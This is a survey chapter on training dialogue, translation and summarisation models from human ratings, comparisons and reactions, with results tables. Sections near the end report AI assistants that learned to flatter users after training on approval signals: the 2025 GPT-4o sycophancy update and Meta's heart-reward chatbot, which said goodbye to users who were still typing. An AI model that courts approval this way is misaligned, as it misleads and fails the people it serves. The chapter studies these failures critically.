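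Ninety Mechanical Turk workers talked to the finished chatbots and rated each from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The team compared its policies with DBCQ, an adaptation of an existing offline method. DBCQ samples words from the pretrained model and picks the one with the highest Q value.

In 2019 the researchers mentioned only in a footnote that reinforcement learning had not improved quality ratings over the pretrained model. The pretrained model's figures, included in the table, appeared a year later in an appendix to Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. Votes are in standard deviations above or below the average, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals.

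| Chatbot | Quality | Total of the five ratings | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 3.11 | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 0.19 |
| DBCQ | 1.64 | 10.58 ± 1.55 | −0.23 |
| Q-learning | 1.87 | 11.91 ± 1.58 | −0.16 |
| Q-learning with dropout | 1.85 | 11.07 ± 1.82 | −0.07 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.38 | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 0.02 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 2.33 | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 0.13 |
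| Ψ-learning with KL penalty towards an average of several models | 2.60 | 14.44 ± 1.96 | 0.13 |

The KL penalty clearly helped, preventing much of the harm that offline Q-learning would otherwise have done. Dropout on its own made no clear difference to the ratings. Even the best trained policy scored about four points below the pretrained model it started from.

The team also trained a separate policy on each reward. The one trained on users' sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.40, compared with 13.00 for the one trained on up and down votes. Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were a more scalable way to learn what people like. The evidence for this is thin, because the 2.4-point gap is barely larger than its margin of error of about 2.2, and sentiment was the best of eight rewards tested.

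All the policies trained on the combined rewards became more polite, supportive and cheerful. One of them answered "hey, what's up?" with a reply that included "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Among the policies trained on a single reward, the one trained to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful, and the one trained to make users type more became very polite. New users didn't type more in response, which the team attributed to the small number of recordings.

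For the 2020 follow-up, the team had 45,179 exchanges, about three times as many as before, and chose its rewards more carefully. Users' votes were too rare to train on directly, so the team used them to assess 30 candidate rewards, checking which were higher for replies that users had voted up. Sentiment, laughter, similarity, questions and a lack of repetition passed this test, but conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, did not.

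Eighty new evaluators again preferred the pretrained model. Its total rating was 16.03, against 12.18 for the best policy trained on the combined rewards. Among policies trained on a single reward, the one trained to avoid repetition came closest, with 15.48. The policy trained on sentiment lost its earlier advantage over the one trained on votes, scoring 14.40 against 14.53. Jaques and colleagues still favoured sentiment because its quality rating was higher, at 2.60 against 2.53, but both ratings had a margin of error of about 0.5.

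### Asking for words

A correction can show a chatbot both that its reply was bad and what a better one would have been, while a frown shows only that the reply was bad. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) studied this with a program that answered questions about films. When the program gave "fantasy" as the writer of *Coraline*, an evaluator pointed out that this was a genre and suggested Henry Selick or Neil Gaiman.

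The program learned from such comments by practising predicting them, a method called *forward prediction*. Given a question and its own answer, it had to pick out the evaluator's next comment. It can predict "No, the answer is Timothy Dalton" only if it rates Timothy Dalton as a likely answer. The network weighs all the possible answers when making this prediction and uses the same weights to choose its own answers, so getting better at one improves the other.

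Li and colleagues first used a simulated teacher to compare online training, which updates the policy after every few exchanges, with batched training, which collects a large set of exchanges between updates. The size of the online batches made little difference. This was convenient because collecting human feedback in large batches is much easier than updating a model while people wait.

However, forward prediction was unstable when each batch was as large as the whole dataset. On simple questions about stories, accuracy was 100% in the third round, 30% in the fourth, 100% in the fifth and 29% in the sixth. Once the program answered nearly everything correctly, the next batch contained almost no negative comments. The program then learned to predict the same comment whatever the answer, and its accuracy fell. Its mistakes drew negative comments again, which allowed it to recover. Training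 equally on different kinds of comment prevented these drops, as did giving random answers half the time.

For the test with people, Li and colleagues trained the program on 1,000 questions with known answers and then collected written feedback on its answers to 10,000 more. They compared forward prediction with *reward-based imitation*, in which the program learns to repeat the answers that earned a reward and ignores the rest.

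| Training after the first 1,000 questions | Accuracy on about 8,000 new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 33.3% |
| Imitating every rewarded answer | 37.5% |
| Forward prediction alone | 35.8% |
| Forward prediction plus imitation of the first 1,000 answers | 43.1% |
| Forward prediction plus imitation of every rewarded answer | 44.1% |

The program reached 43.1% with written comments and no rewards for the new answers, compared with 37.5% with rewards and no comments. Adding the rewards to the comments gained only one more point. The comparison favours comments because the evaluators could see the correct answers while writing and often included them. They could not do this for small talk, which has no set of correct answers.

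Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, tried using corrections to train a small-talk chatbot. The chatbot estimated from the user's latest message whether the user was satisfied. If the estimate fell below 0.5, it apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and it later trained on predicting the answers. If the user seemed satisfied, it kept the user's message as an example to imitate. Imitating users works in small talk because both sides have the same role, whereas a booking system trained this way would learn to make requests instead of handling them.

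The users were crowd workers who followed the request loosely. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% were replies the chatbot could have used word for word. Others listed options or gave the chatbot instructions, such as to name its favourite breakfast. Hancock and colleagues used all the answers without cleaning them.

The researchers measured how often the chatbot could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates. Trained on 20,000 human exchanges, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users raised this to 35.4%, adding 60,000 corrections raised it to 37.8%, and adding both raised it to 39.7%. With 131,000 human exchanges, adding both raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 corrections improved accuracy about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each correction addressed something the chatbot had got wrong.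 Retraining halfway through collection, so that later corrections addressed newer mistakes, added another 0.4 percentage points. The test measures how well the chatbot recognises human replies, so higher accuracy may not mean that users enjoyed talking to it more.

### Training on predicted coherence and interest

Asking users for corrections interrupts their conversation. Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* by asking crowd workers to judge more than 15,000 recorded Alexa Prize conversations. The workers answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply. Two covered coherence (whether the reply was comprehensible and whether it was on topic) and two covered engagement (whether it was interesting and whether the worker would want to continue the conversation). The team had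 found that workers answered such questions much faster than they could rate coherence and engagement directly.

A neural network then learned to predict the four answers. Its predictions had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with separate human ratings of 2,000 replies. It was weakest at predicting whether a reply was interesting. It was right 83% of the time, but only 16% of replies were interesting, so always predicting "no" would have been right 84% of the time.

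Yi and colleagues used the predictions to improve a reply generator in two ways. First, they fine-tuned it to raise the predicted scores while still imitating recorded replies. The scoring network received the generator's probabilities for every word at each position instead of a finished reply, so the algorithm could calculate directly how a small change to the generator would affect the score and did not need REINFORCE.

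The second method left the generator unchanged and used a separate network to choose among its 15 most likely replies. The choice depended on the four predicted answers, but the team trained the network to select replies with higher BLEU scores. The method therefore combined human judgements with BLEU, the word-overlap measure that those judgements were supposed to improve on.

Four evaluators rated 250 exchanges on a scale from 1 to 5. By itself, fine-tuning the generator against the predicted judgements raised coherence from 2.34 to 2.36 and engagement from 1.80 to 1.87. Choosing among 15 replies raised them to 2.42 and 2.16, and combining the two methods raised them to 2.55 and 2.31.

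### Does a pleased user mean a good reply?

Training on reactions assumes that good replies please people and bad ones don't. The 2020 recordings of Jaques and colleagues offer some support for this, since replies that users voted up also tended to draw more positive sentiment and more laughter.

Displeasure is especially easy to detect. After training on only 1,000 rated examples, the satisfaction model that Hancock and colleagues built flagged 84% of the bad replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were bad. They also tried flagging replies based on the chatbot's own uncertainty. This caught nearly all the bad replies, but only 39% of the flagged replies were bad.

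Recognising excellent replies was much harder. Hancock and colleagues trained a model on more than 34,000 examples to identify replies that users had given the top rating. Even when the model was allowed to miss up to 90% of these replies, at most 70% of the ones it picked had actually received the top rating. Unhappy users say similar things, such as "what are you talking about?", but after a very good reply people usually carry on talking.

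The team also tried training the chatbot on its own replies when the user had seemed satisfied. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7% with the smaller starting dataset and from 44.7% to 40.4% with the larger one, so replies that drew no complaint were often still not worth imitating. Users' reactions did carry some information, because training on all of the chatbot's replies lowered accuracy further, to 19.3% and 39.0%.

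The 2020 ratings give a more direct reason for doubt. The Ψ-learning policy drew more positive reactions than any other chatbot in the main comparison, 0.25 standard deviations above average, while the pretrained model was slightly below average. Yet people gave the policy a total rating of 11.30 and the pretrained model 16.03. The largest gap was in diversity, 2.30 against 4.05. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the policy had settled on a narrow range of conversations that had pleased people in the recordings. People may tire of repeated kind remarks, as they may of the generic replies that worried the MILABOT team.

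### Chat products trained on users' reactions in 2025

Two companies later described the results of using reactions to train chat assistants with far more users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

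OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Like a smile or a laugh, these explicit ratings measure whether the user liked the reply. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes had probably made the shift towards flattery worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

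Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it. A test based on whether users are pleased is unlikely to catch a problem that comes from trying too hard to please them. It is unclear how much of the problem came from the votes, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, which users do for only about 0.1% of replies. They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million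 prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. As in the small experiments of 2019, the chatbot became more cheerful, and it used more exclamation marks. The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model trained on experts' comparisons.

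Before training, Han and colleagues had checked whether hearts were a sign of lasting satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation between users doesn't show that a chatbot trained to attract hearts will keep people coming back. People seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so the reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals of unsafe requests, and the safety reward had to counteract this.

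The goodbyes arose because users often send a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues suggested counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only when the user expects the conversation to end.

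## Scores or choices: the translation experiments of 2017 and 2018

People who know both languages can check a translation against the original, whereas small talk has no correct answer. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), the main evaluation campaign in translation research had judges rate translations from 1 to 5 in 2006, and from 2008 to 2016 its official method was ranking competing translations. The campaign used these judgements to evaluate finished systems. In 2017 and 2018, researchers investigated whether such judgements could also train a system, and whether ratings or comparisons worked better.

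### Simulated evaluators

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, wanted to know how much human sloppiness a learning algorithm could tolerate before anyone paid for real ratings. They treated each translation's BLEU score as its true rating s, between 0 and 1, and distorted it in three ways:

- **Coarse ratings.** People choose from a few stars, so the score became round(g·s)/g. With g = 5, only six different scores remain.
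- **Noisy ratings.** A random error imitated the spread of real opinions. To measure that spread, the team used 7,200 translations that several Mechanical Turk workers had each scored out of 100. The workers were closest on very good and very bad translations. When the average score was 50, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 33.
- **Skewed ratings.** The score became s^ρ, where ρ above 1 imitates a harsh evaluator and ρ below 1 a generous one.

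The policy translated TED talks into English from German or Chinese. For each sentence, it produced one translation, received one score and made a REINFORCE-style update, with a second network supplying the baseline. With undistorted scores, one pass through about 167,000 German sentences raised the average sentence score from 38.3 to 41.1. For Chinese, the average rose from 32.8 to 33.9.

| Distortion | Effect on the gain |
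|---|---|
| Six or more possible scores | None |
| Only two possible scores | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| A fifth of the variance of human ratings | None |
| The full variance of human ratings | About 30% smaller |
| Most degrees of skew | At most 10% smaller |
| Extreme harshness (ρ = 4) | Up to 35% smaller |

Learning still worked with random noise because the REINFORCE update is proportional to r − b. If an evaluator's errors average zero for every translation, they don't change the average update. They do make individual updates more erratic, so the policy needs more of them. Coarseness and skew change the reward but never put a worse translation above a better one. Harshness hurts learning when it squeezes most scores together near zero. For example, at ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008.

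The simulated evaluators were careless, harsh or generous, but they always judged the translation. Real users may judge something else, and the simulation left out this kind of error, which averaging cannot remove.

### Star ratings on eBay

Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could hover over a machine-translated product title, see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) collected about 148,000 of these ratings for 69,412 titles, half of which averaged five stars.

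Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles, following written instructions. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). For one packet of bean seeds, users gave the translated title 1 star and the experts gave it 4.66. The users had no instructions, and they may have been rating the product, its photograph or their experience of buying the product.

The experts did not agree much with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.12. This somewhat understates their agreement, because kappa treats all disagreements as equally large. Three other experts had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. Their kappa was 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings, mostly high ones.

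The team trained its policy offline, raising the probability of each recorded translation in proportion to its rating. BLEU fell from 28.38 to 28.19. When the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings among the titles, BLEU was also 28.19, so the policy had learned nothing from the real ratings. The algorithm itself could learn, since it reached 30.19 with simulated ratings based on BLEU.

Training a reward model on the ratings did not make them more useful. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with the ratings of titles kept out of training, and it badly overrated translations with major faults. In a small case of over-optimisation, a policy trained using the model gained 1.49 points of predicted reward but almost no BLEU, and its translation error rate (TER) rose from 57.6 to 64.3. TER is the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, as a percentage of the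 reference's length.

The policy improved by imitating the recorded translations, whatever their ratings, because these came from eBay's own system and the policy had not been trained on product titles before. It reached a BLEU score of 34.35 when it imitated only the five-star translations, 34.16 with an equally large random selection, and 34.47 with all the recorded translations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

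### Searches as feedback

The eBay team had more success with feedback that users gave without meaning to. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the words of the query were probably good words for that product. One translated title for the search "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) used "cerradura" for lock. It contained one of the two query words, so its *query recall*, the share of query words that appear in the translation, was 0.5.

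After filtering out faulty searches, the team had 164,065 clicked titles with their queries. The policy received a reward for each word that matched or nearly matched the query, so credit went to individual words instead of the whole title. It was also trained to keep imitating the recorded translations, because otherwise it would have learned to write only query words.

| Training | BLEU | Query recall |
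|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Imitating recorded translations, with a BLEU reward | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| Imitating recorded translations, with a reward for query words | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Nearly all of the six-point gain in BLEU came from exposure to product titles, as it had with the star ratings. The search signal added 0.13 points of BLEU and lowered TER by about one point. It also added five points of query recall, but this was what the reward measured. The policy learned from the searches which words shoppers use, which is useful to a shop but is only one part of translation quality.

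### A controlled comparison

After the eBay result, Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the star ratings had failed because they were unreliable. In a controlled study at Heidelberg University, they tested whether careful evaluators would do better with ratings or with comparisons.

The material was 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations, one from a general translation system and the other from a version adapted to TED talks. The team chose pairs of similar length whose automatic quality scores differed as much as possible.

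Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen people saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All were university students fluent in both languages, and none saw a reference translation. A quarter of the material came up twice, to test whether each person answered consistently.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
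|---|---|---|
| Between evaluators | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between evaluators, after standardising | 0.28 | not possible |
| Each evaluator with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Evaluators agreed with each other no more on comparisons than on ratings. Each evaluator's own judgements seemed more consistent for comparisons, but evaluators varied so much that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Evaluators found comparisons slightly easier, giving them 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), compared with 4.8 for ratings.

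Evaluators found different cases difficult in the two tasks. Those who gave ratings struggled to weigh one kind of error against another, especially in a long sentence with a single serious mistake. They disagreed most about omissions, such as a fluent translation that left out the second of two sentences. Those who made comparisons struggled when the translations were nearly the same. All fourteen preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities". But the published averages imply that they split eight to six on a sentence about a man named Heinrich, where one version ended "just because of the time of his birth" and the other "only due to the time of his birth".

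### Repairing the ratings

Standardising removes differences in how people use a scale. As in PARADISE, it subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, but here separately for each evaluator.

Suppose a harsh evaluator, Ana, and a generous one, Ben, rate the same four translations:

| Translation | Ana | Ben | Ana, standardised | Ben, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
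| 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ana's ratings have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while Ben's have an average of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They rank the translations identically, yet alpha for their raw ratings is −0.3, which is worse than chance. Subtracting each rater's average raises alpha to only about 0.8, because Ana's ratings are still twice as spread out as Ben's. Dividing by each rater's standard deviation as well raises it to 1.

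In the Heidelberg study, standardising the ratings raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. This was the only statistically significant difference in agreement, so the data do not show that standardised ratings were more reliable than comparisons. The method also assumes that every evaluator saw translations of similar quality. If Ana had received worse translations than Ben, standardising would have hidden the difference.

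A comparison can't be standardised in this way because it contains no number to shift or rescale. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, count this as an advantage of ratings. Another is that ratings show how good a translation is, whereas "no preference" could mean that both translations are excellent or both are useless. A researcher can also turn ratings into comparisons, as one of the first summarisation teams did, but can't recover the ratings from comparisons.

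The first advantage is smaller than it sounds, because comparisons mostly avoid the fault that standardising corrects in ratings. A rater's harshness affects both translations in a comparison equally, so Ana and Ben would both choose translation 3 over translation 1 without any correction. Neither format removes disagreement about what makes a translation good.

### Dropping evaluators and translations

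Kreutzer and colleagues next removed the evaluators who were least consistent with themselves. For ratings, they kept the eight people whose self-consistency was at least 0.49, and agreement among them was 0.51 after their ratings were standardised. For comparisons, they kept the five people whose self-consistency was at least 0.66, and agreement among them was 0.39.

The team also tried keeping all the raters and removing the translations they disagreed on most. With at least 70% of the material left, alpha was 0.32 for ratings and 0.35 for comparisons, whereas ratings had the higher alpha when the team removed raters instead.

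Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later cited 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that comparisons are no easier to judge reliably than ratings, at least in translation. OpenAI, by contrast, they said, had adopted comparisons without testing their reliability. OpenAI's researchers had in fact measured agreement on comparisons, but had not compared it with agreement on ratings of the same texts.

The figures of 0.51 and 0.39 are weak evidence for ranking the two formats. They come from eight and five people, selected with different thresholds after the results were in. Both are below 0.667, the level under which social scientists commonly discard data. A rater can also be perfectly self-consistent without judging well, for example by always picking the longer translation. Removing disputed translations raises agreement almost by definition, and it discards the cases from which a policy might learn most.

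The alphas for ratings and comparisons also measure slightly different things. Evaluators can agree on ratings partly because some German sentences are harder to translate than others, which makes both of their translations bad. Comparisons remove this source of agreement because both translations are of the same sentence. However, the selection of pairs probably favoured comparisons, because the team had looked for large differences in quality, while two samples from a single policy are often much closer.

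### From judgements to better translations

The next step was to test whether a reward model could learn from the judgements. For ratings, the model learned to predict the average standardised rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For comparisons, it learned to predict the share of evaluators who preferred each translation, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

The human judgements were too few to train a neural network, so Kreutzer and colleagues added 90,000 translations of other texts, scored automatically with BLEU. Each training batch had an 80% chance of coming from this extra material. The reward models therefore learned mostly from BLEU scores. The researchers reported no run with the extra material alone, which would have shown how much the 800 judged translations added.

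The team tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with TER. A good model's rewards should have a strong negative correlation with TER, since better translations need fewer edits. The team then used each model to train a policy that started with a BLEU score of 27.0 on TED talks. During sampling, they kept the policy close to its most likely translations so that the reward model could still judge its output. The KL penalty serves a similar purpose.

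As a check, they repeated everything with simulated judgements, which they calculated from BLEU and which therefore contained no human inconsistency.

| Result | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with TER, ratings | −0.22 | −0.26 |
| Correlation with TER, comparisons | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| BLEU after training, ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| BLEU after training, comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |

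Ratings gave better results than comparisons at both stages. Kreutzer and colleagues took this as evidence that more reliable judgements produce a better reward model, which in turn produces a better policy. The results in the right-hand column count against that explanation. Simulated comparisons are perfectly reliable, yet they did no better than human ones, and the gap between simulated ratings and simulated comparisons was at least as large as the gap between the human versions. The disadvantage of comparisons must have come largely from how the reward model learned from them.

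There are two likely causes. One is that the correlation with TER was calculated across translations of many sentences, whereas every training comparison involved two translations of the same sentence. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so these comparisons did not teach the model whether a good translation of one sentence deserved a higher reward than a mediocre translation of another. Policy training had a similar problem because its baseline was a running average over different sentences.

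The other likely cause is the extra material. To turn BLEU scores into comparisons, the team put them into the Bradley–Terry formula as if they were rewards. A translation scoring 0.6 then has only a 57% chance of beating one scoring 0.3, and a perfect translation has only a 73% chance of beating a worthless one. The outcomes of most comparisons the model learned from were therefore close to random.

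Keeping only the eight self-consistent evaluators nearly doubled agreement on ratings, but the correlation with TER moved only from −0.22 to −0.23, and BLEU stayed at 28.1. For comparisons, filtering slightly weakened the correlation.

This is less surprising once one considers averages instead of individuals. If k evaluators make independent errors and their agreement is alpha, the reliability of their average is roughly

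k · alpha / (1 + (k − 1) · alpha).

The estimated reliability of the average rating is 0.86 for all sixteen evaluators, whose alpha is 0.28, and 0.89 for the eight best, whose alpha is 0.51. For comparisons, going from fourteen evaluators to five lowers the reliability of the average from about 0.81 to 0.76. Discarding half or more of the evaluators made those who remained look much more reliable individually, but it hardly improved the average ratings that the reward model learned from, and it made the averages for comparisons less reliable.

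The reward models were still worth training, since BLEU reached 28.1 with them and only 27.5 when the team used the 800 ratings directly. But 28.1 is a modest result. Imitating human translations of TED talks would have gained up to seven points, and training with an automatic score for every sampled translation gained 5.5. The small spread between repeated training runs is also misleading, because every run used the same evaluators and translations. The team judged the final translations only with automatic scores and didn't ask people whether they preferred them.

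### Whether the reward caused the gain

Another doubt is that a policy can gain about one BLEU point for reasons unrelated to its reward. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) argued that this often happened. A trained policy mostly samples words to which it already assigns high probability. Rewarding those samples raises their probability further, even if less likely words would be better.

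In simulations by Choshen and colleagues with a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, the best word became the policy's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In a real translation system, the correct word was outside the top three in about half of the cases where the system's first choice was wrong. Training that system with a BLEU reward raised its BLEU score only from 30.31 to 30.73. They also found that giving every translation the same reward brought similar improvements.

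Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that how much the reward matters depends on how much the policy has left to learn. When they trained a policy further on TED talks it had already been trained on, no method gained much more than half a point. When they adapted a policy trained on general text to TED talks, a BLEU reward raised its score from 20.35 to 22.62, while a constant reward gained at most 0.1. Subtracting the average reward, so that below-average translations became less likely, raised the score to 24.53.

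The Heidelberg policy was also being adapted from general text to TED talks, and its training subtracted an average reward too, so its gain probably came from the reward. It is less certain how much of that reward came from the students, because BLEU scores made up a large share of the reward model's training data.

### Showing two translations without asking for a choice

A later experiment with professionals separated the effect of seeing translations side by side from the effect of having to choose between them, which the Heidelberg study had combined. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three translators judge each text in three formats. In the first, the translators marked and graded the errors in one translation at a time. In the second, they did the same with two translations on screen. In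 the third, they said which of two translations was better and by how much. To compare the formats fairly, the team converted every result into a win, a loss or a tie before calculating alpha.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

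These professional evaluators agreed on plain choices about as much as the Heidelberg students had, but their pairs were harder to judge because Song and colleagues had picked systems of similar quality. Choosing was hardly more reliable than marking errors in one text at a time, but it cost about a third less.

Agreement was highest when translators marked errors in both texts together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it the same way only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, but 68% of the time if they saw them side by side. Part of the benefit of comparison may therefore come from seeing the alternative. Evaluators can see it while still judging each text on its own, as MILABOT's evaluators did when they scored four replies on one screen.

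## The first summarisers trained on human judgements, 2018 and 2019

What belongs in a summary depends on who will read it and why. The fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy is essential in a summary of the assassination but matters much less in one of Kennedy's childhood. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, used this example to argue against training a single summariser for everybody. Their system, developed at the Technical University of Darmstadt, asked a reader to compare a few summaries and then trained a policy only for that reader and that set of news articles.

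### A few questions about one set of articles

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) introduced the first version. Its policy built a 100-word summary by copying whole sentences from about ten articles on the same topic. At each step it could only add another sentence or stop.

The main obstacle was the number of questions. An earlier method of learning from comparisons needed hundreds of thousands of answers, even from a simulated user who never made a mistake. It used each answer for one small update to the policy and then discarded it. APRIL instead used the answers to train a reward model, and the policy could then practise against that model without any further questions:

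1. The program made 10,000 candidate summaries by picking sentences at random.
2. It presented two candidates at a time, and the user chose the better one. The number of questions was either 10 or 100.
3. A Bradley–Terry model learned a reward from the answers, using 200 features based on the word pairs in each summary.
4. The policy practised by building 5,000 summaries. Its reward for each one was the share of other summaries that the model ranked lower.

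Ten answers are far too few to set 200 weights, so Gao and colleagues combined the learned reward with a fixed formula that favoured summaries covering much of the articles with little repetition. The learned reward counted for 30% of the total after 10 questions and 70% after 100. After ten answers, the learned reward alone ranked summaries no better than the formula alone.

To learn more from each answer, the program had the user compare the summaries whose estimated quality was most uncertain. After 100 answers from an error-free simulated user, the learned ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the user's true ranking, compared with 0.38 when pairs were chosen at random and 0.30 for the formula alone. With the most error-prone simulated user, the correlation was 0.33 for the selected pairs and 0.31 for random ones, so choosing pairs carefully helped little when the answers were unreliable.

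The 2019 version picked summaries that were as different as possible, because those are easier for people to choose between. It also carried one summary over from each question to the next, so a reader who answered ten questions read 11 summaries instead of 20.

### Simulated and real readers

The 2018 system, APRIL, was trained only on answers from simulated users, whose choices the researchers calculated from ROUGE scores. Seven real people then judged summaries on three topics, and all seven preferred APRIL's to the earlier method's. They did not see a summary produced without any users' answers, so this test could not show whether the answers had helped.

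In the 2019 study, 12 people each compared ten pairs of summaries. They averaged 43 seconds per pair, but took 102 seconds to mark the important word pairs in a single summary. They also rated comparisons as more user-friendly, at 3.8 out of 5 against 2.4 for marking word pairs.

Gao and colleagues compared these choices with a quality score from 0 to 10, again calculated from ROUGE. When the scores of two summaries differed by about 1 point, 7 of the 12 people chose the one with the higher score, and when another pair differed by about 5 points, all 12 did. The researchers modelled this pattern with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the difference in quality scores divided by 2.14 as the reward gap. The formula gives probabilities of 62% and 91% for the two pairs, and the researchers used it to generate the answers of a more realistic simulated user. Under this formula, every departure from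 ROUGE counts as a reader's mistake, so a reader who consistently wanted something that the reference summaries left out would appear to be choosing carelessly.

On one test set, ten answers from this simulated user raised ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, from 37.3 to 38.8, and 100 answers raised it to 40.7. A policy trained directly on the simulated user's scores reached 49.2, so ten answers achieved about an eighth of that gain and 100 answers less than a third.

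Real readers trained the system in only one experiment. Seven people answered ten questions on each of three topics, then chose between a summary that used their answers and one that did not. They preferred the summary that used their answers by six votes to one on the first topic, five to two on the second and four to three on the third. Random choices would produce 15 or more votes out of 21 for that summary about 4% of the time. On the third topic, the answers lowered the average ROUGE-based score by 0.75 points, yet most readers still preferred the result.

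This is some evidence that ten answers can improve a summary, but not that they adapted it to an individual. In a second test, the same seven people rated six of these summaries, most of them shaped by other people's answers. The summaries averaged 3.4, 4.0 and 3.7 out of 5 on the three topics, compared with 3.2, 2.5 and 2.3 for the earlier method. Gao and colleagues did not test whether readers preferred a summary shaped by their own answers to one shaped by somebody else's. If readers mostly want the same things, it makes more sense to collect judgements once and use them for every article.

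### A reward for every article

In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation* (2019), Gao, Meyer and colleagues trained a reward model that worked for new sets of articles, though they used ROUGE in place of human judgements. The system trained a new policy against the same reward model for each set.

They also proved a limit on how far the result could fall short. Suppose the learned ranking never misplaces a summary by more than ε places, and the policy's average rank in that ranking is within δ places of the top. Then its average rank in the true ranking is within ε + δ places of the top. The proof is short, because switching from the learned ranking to the true one moves each summary, and therefore the average, by at most ε places. But the condition on ε is demanding, since it covers every possible summary. If the model ranks a single terrible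 summary first, ε becomes very large, and training pushes the policy towards that summary.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced ROUGE with human ratings. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had collected these ratings to evaluate summarisers in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. The data covered 2,500 summaries of 500 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each article had four summaries from neural networks and one from a person. Five crowd workers rated each summary's overall quality as −1, 0 or 1, and Böhm and colleagues used the average.

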